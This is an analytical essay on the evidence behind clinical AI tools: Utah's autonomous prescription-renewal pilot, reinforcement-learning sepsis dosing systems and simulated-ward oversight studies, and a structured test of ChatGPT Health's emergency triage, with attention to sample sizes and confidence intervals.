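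A fairer calculation would have two physicians review every case. Suppose the second physicians would also have approved 91% of all the recommendations. Both physicians would then have approved 85%, only one 12%, and neither 3%. The two would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases, slightly less often than either agreed with the software. These figures fit the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. But if doctors disagree about one renewal in eight, one doctor's agreement with the software is weak evidence that a renewal is safe.

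The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the renewals from information the software had collected. They could notice a missing blood test, but not a symptom the patient had never mentioned. The office has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare and the state's slides both mention it but give no findings.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page updated about three months into the pilot, is somewhat reassuring about severity. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing anything from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system fail found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet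 have robust evidence of benefit.

The escalations that physicians thought unnecessary also put patients at risk of running out of medicine while they wait for a doctor. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state says it is in no hurry to see that change. Tuning would also weaken the evidence from phase one, since the physicians would have reviewed a more cautious version.

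### What 250 patients can show

Suppose phase one covers 250 patients, with one request each, and the reviewers find no serious errors. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% if the reviewers notice every serious error, or 2.4% if they notice only half. If they also find none in phase two, the 1.2% limit would fall to about 0.24%, but by then the software would have acted on 1,000 patients' requests before any doctor checked them.

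There is much less evidence about individual drugs. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 entries, each entry would have about 1.3 patients, and one correct decision about a drug is compatible with an error rate of up to 95% for that drug. In practice, the patients will cluster around common medicines for blood pressure and cholesterol. If one request in 500 is for flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug on the original list, there is a 61% chance that phase one will include no requests for it.

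Drug interactions are even harder to cover. The 192 entries can form 18,336 different pairs, not counting pairs with medicines outside the list. A patient on five drugs has ten pairs, so even 250 such patients would supply at most 2,500, and many would repeat the same few common combinations. Most pairs are harmless, and software can look up known interactions in a database, but the reviews would still provide almost no direct evidence of how it handles the rare dangerous pairs.

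Sampling in phase three won't reliably find harmful renewals either. If ten occurred in a month, a 5% random sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. A monthly review could also come after the patient has taken most of a 30-day supply.

Constructed scenarios would be a better way to look for these errors. Testers could write requests from a woman who has become pregnant while taking lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, or from a man on apixaban who mentions black stools only when asked. A few dozen such cases could expose a dangerous gap before the physicians reduce their review.

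### The company's earlier test

Doctronic's application to the state cites a much higher agreement rate, from a study that Pavelle and Oskowitz co-authored. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 of 500 urgent-care video or telephone visits (99.2%, 95% Wilson interval 98.0% to 99.7%), so chance is not the main problem with the figure.

The main problem is that the study tested the software on urgent-care patients, who usually have a new complaint, whereas the pilot's patients want to continue a drug for a chronic condition. The standard for a match may also have been loose. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% the plans matched although the diagnoses differed. This can be legitimate, as when two minor infections need the same rest and fluids, but it makes the 99.2% match between plans less impressive.

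Even if all 500 patients had wanted renewals, agreement on ordinary cases would show little about how well the software handles rare interactions. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves a dangerous interaction, and the software misses every one but handles all other requests correctly. It would still be right 99.9% of the time. A sample of 500 requests would contain no dangerous case about 61% of the time, and the software could then score 100%.

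### The medical board's request for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected on clinical grounds that a renewal gives a clinician the chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep refilling without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

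The agreement partly addresses that danger by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician. But the software cannot change a dose, so a patient who needs a lower one depends on the software to detect this and escalate the case.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and that the board's role was advisory. They objected that such recommendations should come from public meetings, and noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data, and the two sides have since formed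 a joint working group.

The reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because a doctor approves the prescription before patients in phase one get the drug. But the agreement phases out that approval, so the reply answers the board's wider concern poorly.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. In its letter, the College argues that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and that an evaluation should also look for missed problems, wrong denials and unequal effects across patient groups. It also raises automation bias, which may have inflated the 91% figure. The pilot could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, as simulation studies do, provided that a safeguard stopped the planted ones from reaching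 a pharmacy.

Critics also worry about who would pay for an injury. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the system. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether the company would bear the responsibility a signing doctor normally bears. TechTarget reports that she also worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Pavelle already hopes to add diabetes and weight-loss injections once the system has proved safe.

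### Access to health records

Some critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts much of their argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, while a full record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The office acknowledges that this history matters most in chronic disease, which is the pilot's focus.

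It considered three options:

- require the patient's record, or a free video or telephone visit that would create one;
- recommend the record or the visit, and ask patients who decline both for their reason;
- leave the rules unchanged.

The office recommended this but did not require it. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and argued that a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot might help most. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little information. Covering doctors work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. These are fair comparisons for a single refill, although a pharmacist often knows the patient and can ask questions in person. The pilot has no comparison group, so its results cannot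 show whether the software is safer or more dangerous than a covering doctor.

The office did propose stricter rules for particular drugs, including taking flecainide off the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the request to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days. The software would never be allowed to renew a short tapering course of steroids by itself. The office also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to exempt renewals from a damages cap of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The later slides for the medical board list the removal of one drug, better record requirements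 and clearer liability terms among the pilot's enhancements.

Two of the office's reasons for not requiring records are weak. One is that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, the office gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a record, and both kinds of drug are on the list. It also asks for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, another listed drug. The other is that a physician reviews every renewal before release, which will no longer be true in phase two.

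## Sepsis in intensive care: from patient records to simulated bedsides

Doctronic's reviewers could check most renewals against a guideline, but doctors who treat sepsis in intensive care have no comparable standard for two of their most frequent decisions: how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give. Intravenous fluid increases blood volume, and vasopressors, such as noradrenaline, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of both can leave organs short of blood. But too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can reduce the blood supply to the gut or fingers.

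### No agreed best dose

The usual target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, but randomised trials comparing targets have found no difference in deaths, according to Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They add that treatments that quickly improve blood pressure or urine output can reduce long-term survival. Nobody knows how much fluid an individual patient needs, when to start a vasopressor, or how to balance the two. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international task force, has made personalised dosing a research priority, as Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

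Doctors differ in how much fluid they would give the same patient with sepsis. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive care doctors assessed simulated patients with sepsis. Their fluid doses differed from the group's mean for the same patient by an average of 217 ml per hour. Over a full day, that difference would come to more than five litres.

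A tester therefore can't score a dose against a known best answer. Specialists can still recognise an extreme dose as dangerous or rate the alternatives, and researchers can look at what happened to similar patients.

### How the AI Clinician learned from records

Early software for sepsis predicted how much fluid a patient would need. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes a model by Celi and colleagues that used first-day data from 3,014 patients to predict their fluid needs on the second day with 77.8% accuracy. But hospital records show how much fluid doctors gave, which may not be the amount that would have helped most.

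In 2018, a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which recommended doses for patients with sepsis. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to good results later on. A chess program can learn this way by playing millions of games, but the AI Clinician could not experiment on patients, so it learned from decisions that doctors had already made.

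*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* gives the main steps. The team took the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They cut each record into four-hour blocks and sorted every block into one of 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar measurements. The treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and vasopressor along the other.

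For each state and dose, the software estimated how often patients moved to each of the other states over the next four hours. Survival to 90 days earned a reward. Working backwards from survival or death, the software could then give every choice a value. In outline:

value of dose *a* in state *s* = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × value of *s′*

Here *s′* is a possible next state, P is the estimated probability of reaching it, and the value of *s′* is the value of the best choice available there. Suppose one dose brings 70% of patients to a state with a 90% chance of survival and 30% to a state with a 50% chance. Its value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. If another dose brings half the patients to each state, its value is 70%. The software recommends the first dose, even if the second raises blood pressure faster.

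This works only if the 750 states capture everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. If doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who looked sicker than their measurements indicated, the drug will appear more harmful than it is. IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. A good system would produce this pattern, but it could also occur if doctors departed from those doses mainly when a patient was unusually ill.

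Komorowski and colleagues restricted the software to doses that doctors had chosen fairly often. Even so, the recommended dose was rare in many states. They report that it made up more than 5% of doctors' choices in 513 of the 750 states, and so 5% or less in the other 237.

### Judging a policy that nobody has used

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to every state. To estimate how patients would have fared under the AI Clinician's policy, the team used weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the software advises, and most of all to those whose doctors did so when few others would have. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the record:

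weight = Π (probability that the software makes the recorded choice / probability that doctors make it)

The estimated outcome is then the weighted average:

estimate = Σ (weight × outcome) / Σ weight

If the software always recommends a single dose, the top of the fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch removes the patient from the estimate. If the software instead assigns some probability to every dose, a mismatch only reduces the patient's weight.

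An invented example shows how quickly the usable data shrink. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, each with four dosing decisions. For 900 of them, all four decisions are ordinary, and doctors make the software's choice 80% of the time. The other 100 patients each have two ordinary decisions and two hard ones, and doctors make the software's choice on only 10% of the hard ones.

| Patients | Chance that all four choices match | Patients who match | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
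|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with ordinary decisions | 41% | 369 | 2.4 | 85% |
| 100 with two hard decisions | 0.64% | 1 | 156 | 15% |

One match in the second row is close to the expected number, 0.64. For weighted data, the effective sample size is usually calculated as:

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

In the example, the effective sample size is 42, so the records of 1,000 patients carry about as much information as those of 42 patients who had received the software's treatment. If 74 of the 369 ordinary patients died, the estimated death rate under the software is 17% if the one hard case survived and 32% if that patient died. There is a 53% chance that none of the hard cases match. The effective sample size would then rise to 369, making the estimate look more reliable, but it would contain no information about the patients for whom the software's advice was most unusual.

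Real records are longer, averaging about 14 time steps for the AI Clinician's patients. If doctors had a 50% chance of making the software's choice at each step, independently of the other steps, a 14-step record would have about a one in 16,000 chance of matching throughout, and a database of 17,083 such patients would contain about one complete match. In practice, doctors and the software probably agree more often on stable patients who need little treatment, so there would be more complete matches, but they would tend to be healthier patients.

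### The criticism and the reply

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019. In most of their runs, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' actual decisions.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the method evaluates the zero-drug policy, it discards every patient who received either drug, so only the healthiest remain. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. They also pointed out that the doctors' own policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI Clinician's is, yet it scored the lowest of the three.

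The reply explains the strange result well, but its explanation also shows that the method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors. The differences between the policies rule out the crudest version of the bias, but they don't show that patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice were as ill as those whose treatment did not. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their confidence intervals may be biased.

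Jeter and colleagues also showed one patient's blood pressure alongside the doses their software suggested. Komorowski and colleagues dismissed this as a hand-picked case from a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They were right that a different model's advice was not evidence against the AI Clinician.

The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to give more weight to avoiding low blood pressure in the short term. Komorowski and colleagues defended 90-day survival as the outcome that matters to patients, which seems right given the trials of blood pressure targets. They conceded that four-hour blocks are coarse, which matters because a patient in shock can deteriorate in minutes.

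To show that their model fitted the data, Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but it tests the model only on treatment that patients received. Overall, they defended the paper as a proof of concept and said the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

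### A simulated bedside with unsafe advice

Festor and colleagues, a team that includes several of the AI Clinician's developers, then studied whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. They recruited 38 intensive care doctors for a simulated ward in London with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI's advice. A researcher played the nurse. The team invented all the recommendations instead of using a real AI system. They told the doctors that the software had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

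Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. After examining a patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, gave a confidence rating and said whether a senior opinion would help. The AI's recommendation then appeared, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

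Four of the six recommendations were safe, including the first, which let the doctor build some trust. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

| Response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor stopped it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

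The study's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes doctors who let the advice through but asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped it. Doctors themselves stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (published interval 75% to 91%) and let about 13 through. The interval was calculated as if the 76 responses were independent, although they came from 38 doctors and only six patient scenarios.

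Stopping 29% of the safe recommendations would also matter in a real unit. In the simulation, a third of the advice was unsafe. If the true share were 1%, doctors with the same habits would stop about eight of the ten unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. Nearly every intervention would then be a false alarm, and doctors might begin to let more recommendations of both kinds through, which would make automation bias more likely.

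In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the advice. The preprint *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) reports that the doctor held firm in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors switched from stopping the dangerous dose to accepting it. The published interval for the share who held firm runs from 87% to 103%, although a share cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval for the share who gave way is about 1.5% to 17%. Some doctors had presumably accepted the dose before the nurse spoke, so the share who gave way would be a little higher among those who had first decided to stop it.

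Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. The higher rate among junior doctors is reassuring only where a senior colleague is available. In the simulation, doctors had no other patients to care for and no time limit. They also had to give exact hourly doses, whereas intensive care doctors usually set a target and let the nurse adjust the dose.

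### Explanations and partial influence

Alongside each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations:

- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives;
- the predicted change in short-term mortality;
- the five measurements that had influenced the advice most;
- the three most influential past patients.

In theory, a doctor could use the explanations to work out why a recommendation was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues had usable eye-tracking data for half of the 38 doctors. These doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation, with no clear increase in looks at the explanations. Festor and colleagues found no sign that doctors went back to the chart or monitor to investigate.

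The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. Doctors rated the explanations fairly useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at them. Every doctor saw all four explanations every time, so the study cannot show whether any explanation changed a decision. A group without explanations could have tested that.

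The stop rate also misses a subtler effect. Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

The researchers found no significant difference in how much safe and unsafe advice influenced doctors. A doctor could refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move their own chosen dose some way towards it.

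### An experiment with imperfect advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined this partial influence more closely in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using advice from a working model. The model finds the 100 cases most similar to a patient in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. With twelve possible treatments, each group averages only about eight cases. If a group had five patients and all survived, the true death rate for that treatment could still be as high as 45%.

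The team first used weighted importance sampling to evaluate the model on 6,928 patients outside its training data. The scores in the table combine survival with changes in organ function, and positive scores favour the AI.

| Patients | AI's score minus doctors' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Very different treatments all plausible | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
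| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| High score for severity of illness | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The model appeared to beat the doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared in three of the four groups of complex cases. The drop was statistically significant for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely and for those with many abnormal results. Doctors would most want advice on these patients. The model's advice is also harder to evaluate for them, because doctors' choices vary more and fewer match the model's.

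The team then ran an experiment from October to December 2025, giving 228 American critical care physicians up to six written cases based on real patients, all chosen for their complexity. Each physician decided on treatment for the next four hours. By random assignment, they saw one of three kinds of advice:

- a single recommended treatment;
- two or three options to consider;
- one to three options to avoid.

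Each physician also decided one randomly selected case without advice. Before recruitment, five specialists who had not seen the AI's output agreed on a rating from 1 to 7 for every available plan. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
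| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The evidence that a single recommendation helped physicians more than no advice is suggestive at best, with an odds ratio of 1.69 and a p-value of 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. The abstract emphasises a less useful comparison, between the 56.3% these physicians scored and the 31.8% they would have scored by always following the recommendation. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because physicians who ignored the advice completely would have scored about 47%. The single recommendation did clearly beat advice on which options to avoid, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from relying on the AI too much.

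### Treatments the AI had not named

To study partial influence, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid with four choices for fluid and three for vasopressors. A plan was adjacent to the AI's if it matched it on one treatment and was one step away on the other. In this illustration, the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor.

| | No vasopressor | One vasopressor | Several vasopressors |
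|---|---|---|---|
| Diuretic (removes fluid) | | | |
| No fluid | | Adjacent | |
| Up to 1 litre | Adjacent | **AI's plan** | Adjacent |
| More than 1 litre | | Adjacent | |

With a single recommendation, physicians chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests some unwarranted reliance. The share of adjacent plans depended on the quality of the advice. It fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise by itself was not statistically significant.

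Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians recognised weak advice, reconsidered the case and adapted the advice into something better. Seven participants did write that the AI had made them think harder, five of them in the single-recommendation group. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that every physician moved roughly one step towards the AI's plan, whatever its quality. Those who started next to the plan would then end up on it, and those who started further away would end up next to it. Unaided physicians were more often next to the AI's plan when the advice was good, so this movement could produce the pattern even if nobody recognised bad advice.

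The two explanations lead to different expectations about safety. When the AI's advice was poor, plans adjacent to it were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, with an odds ratio of 48. That ratio depends heavily on where the specialists' preferred plans happened to lie in a handful of cases. If another patient's best plan were on the far side of the grid, moving towards the AI's advice would mean moving away from the best plan. An experiment with many more cases, including some where the best plan is far from the advice, could distinguish careful adaptation from simple drift.

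The AI's advice on which options to avoid also did some harm. When it wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing such a treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Like other omissions, failing to choose a good treatment may be hard for a clinician to notice.

"Optimal" here means rated highest by five experienced specialists, and nobody knows whether patients on those plans would have survived more often. Unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different plans per case from 14 to 16 options. Some of that variation is probably error, and some may be reasonable disagreement with the panel.

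### The AVA Clinician Turing Test

Another way to test advice without a reference answer is to ask whether clinicians can tell it from a colleague's. Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, set out a plan to do this with AVA, the AI ventilator assistant. AVA advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. PAIR Center's *Improving Sepsis Care with AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* says the system will cover more than a dozen components of ventilator care, so it addresses different decisions from fluid and vasopressor dosing.

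The protocol calls for 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals. Each clinician would read nine vignettes based on real patients, each paired with a treatment plan. Half of the plans, chosen at random, would come from AVA, and the rest would be the treatment the patient's own clinicians gave. Participants would guess the source of each plan and judge whether it was safe and appropriate. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics board approved the study.

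The main measure is how accurately clinicians identify whether a plan came from AVA or a human. Angeli Gazola and colleagues would treat an inability to tell as a strong early sign of safety, but it seems weaker than that, because human plans can be wrong and a dangerous AI plan might look just like a common human mistake. A system that improved on usual care might also fail the test because its advice looked unfamiliar. The secondary ratings of safety are more informative, since they compare AVA's plans with human plans for the same patients. However, the 350 clinicians would be judging only nine AI plans. If all nine were safe, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of unsafe plans would be 28%.

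The trial appears to have no published results yet. The protocol gave 2026 as the expected date for results, and a copy of the trial registration, Tundra Space's *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-Based Comprehensive Clinical Decision Support for Sepsis and ARDS*, lists May 2026 as the completion date. PAIR Center still listed the project as in progress in July.

### Tests on live patients

The AI Clinician's developers planned to move to real wards in stages, starting with a form of silent running called XP1. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes an observational study in four intensive care units from two NHS trusts, in which off-duty doctors would assess the software's suggestions.

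In the second stage, XP2, the software would run in real time on computers at the bedsides of actual patients. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes it as a feasibility study to prepare for a large randomised trial. The registry record, as copied in Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a planned 64 participants between February and June 2023. The record was last updated on the planned start date and lists the study's status as unknown, so it does not show whether the study took place.

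As of October 2026, I found no clear public evidence of a randomised trial of AI dosing advice for sepsis, although a small or unpublished one may exist. Sivaraman and colleagues write that existing evaluations have either studied the software's output in isolation or measured whether clinicians accepted it, without considering its quality. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (2026), a review of precision medicine in critical care, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. Among the sepsis tools closer to routine use, it lists TREWS, which warns of early deterioration but leaves the doctor to decide the dose.

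A trial with deaths as its main outcome would be far more practical here than in Penda's clinics, because a much larger share of sepsis patients die. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20% would take about 4,200 patients per arm, whereas detecting a one-quarter reduction in deaths at Penda would have taken about 366,000. The sepsis trial would need more patients if it randomised whole units to prevent carry-over to control patients.

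## Emergency triage: the ChatGPT Health test and its replication

ChatGPT Health, a part of OpenAI's ChatGPT, advises the public on health, including how urgently to seek care. No clinician sees its advice before the user acts on it, whereas doctors in the simulated sepsis ward could stop a dangerous dose before a patient received it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

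Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. Their study came out in February and became known for its finding that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The percentage is correct, but it comes from only two clinical scenarios.

### Sixty vignettes in sixteen variants

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs, for a total of 60 vignettes.

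They then produced 16 variants of each vignette by varying whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance. They sent each of the 960 messages in a new conversation. In each one, they asked for a short explanation, a single letter for the level of urgency and a confidence rating, and told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

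Three physicians, all authors of the study, set the reference answers separately, using guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement was very high (kappa 0.90). For 15 of the 30 scenarios, they accepted only one triage level as correct, and the table shows the results for those 15.

| Reference answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
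| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

For the other 15 scenarios, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. For twelve of these, including appendicitis and bleeding from the upper gut, they accepted C or D. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 99.5% of responses to those twelve, but the scoring could not show whether it recognised an emergency, because advice to see a doctor within two days also counted as correct.

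A user would not have been able to spot the errors from the confidence ratings, which averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Even that small difference seems to reflect how hard each vignette was, since confidence did not predict accuracy within the same vignette.

### Where the 52% comes from

The two emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the counts for each scenario in their supplement:

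| Scenario | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| **Original emergencies** | | **33 of 64 (52%)** |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | Both | 0 of 128 |
| **All six emergencies** | | **33 of 192 (17%)** |

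Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The patient in the scenario is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly high. Fast breathing usually lowers it, so a raised level during an attack can mean the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health identified the warning sign in some of its explanations, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

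ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake in the five ketoacidosis failures. It identified early or mild ketoacidosis, then treated stable vital signs as a reason to wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises emergencies with classic signs but misses those in which the danger lies in how the illness is progressing. This fits its explanations well, but two scenarios of one kind and four of the other are too few to establish a general rule. The team also ran the textbook cases about two weeks after the main test, possibly on a different version of the software.

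The 17% for all six emergencies is also a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Adding ten more textbook cases, all handled correctly, would lower it to 6% without any change to the software. Mount Sinai announced that the tool under-triaged "more than half of cases" needing emergency care, but that figure is a percentage of responses. The tool usually failed one of the six scenarios, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 56% for the failure rate by scenario.

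### How much 64 responses can show

If the 64 responses were independent, the interval around 52% would run from about 40% to 63%. However, they came from only four vignettes.

The study does not report an effective sample size, but the four counts above allow a rough estimate. Responses to the same vignette have a correlation of about 0.6. With 16 responses per vignette, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.6, or 10, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent ones. The interval then widens to about 20% to 82%. Treating the two versions of each scenario as a single group lowers the effective sample size to about three and widens the interval to about 13% to 88%. These figures are rough because so few scenarios can't give a precise estimate of the correlation.

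One of the journal's reviewers made the same point, arguing that because the 16 variants had barely changed the advice, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed, and acknowledged in the paper that they had tested few kinds of emergency.

The variants tested whether details that should not matter change the advice. The study found no statistically significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care. But for race, the interval for the odds ratio of under-triage ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so a large disadvantage for Black patients remains possible.

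When two levels were acceptable, remarks that played down the symptoms did raise the share of responses that differed from the standard variant, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, about as many as chance would produce, although the manuscript stressed that most went in that direction.

Another reviewer doubted that emergencies deserved so much attention, because most people with a true emergency would call an ambulance rather than ask a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of health tests, includes emergency referrals, that ChatGPT Health accepts urgent questions at any hour, and that even rare failures could hurt many people because so many use it. These are good reasons to test difficult emergencies. The asthma result is also useful evidence of a repeatable fault, whatever the overall failure rate.

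The authors also argued that 52% is probably a lower bound, since real users write less complete messages than doctors do. Their data give this little support. In the emergency vignettes, 56% of ChatGPT Health's responses under-triaged the patient when the vignette included measurements, compared with 47% when it did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that fuller information made the advice safer.

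### Warnings about suicide

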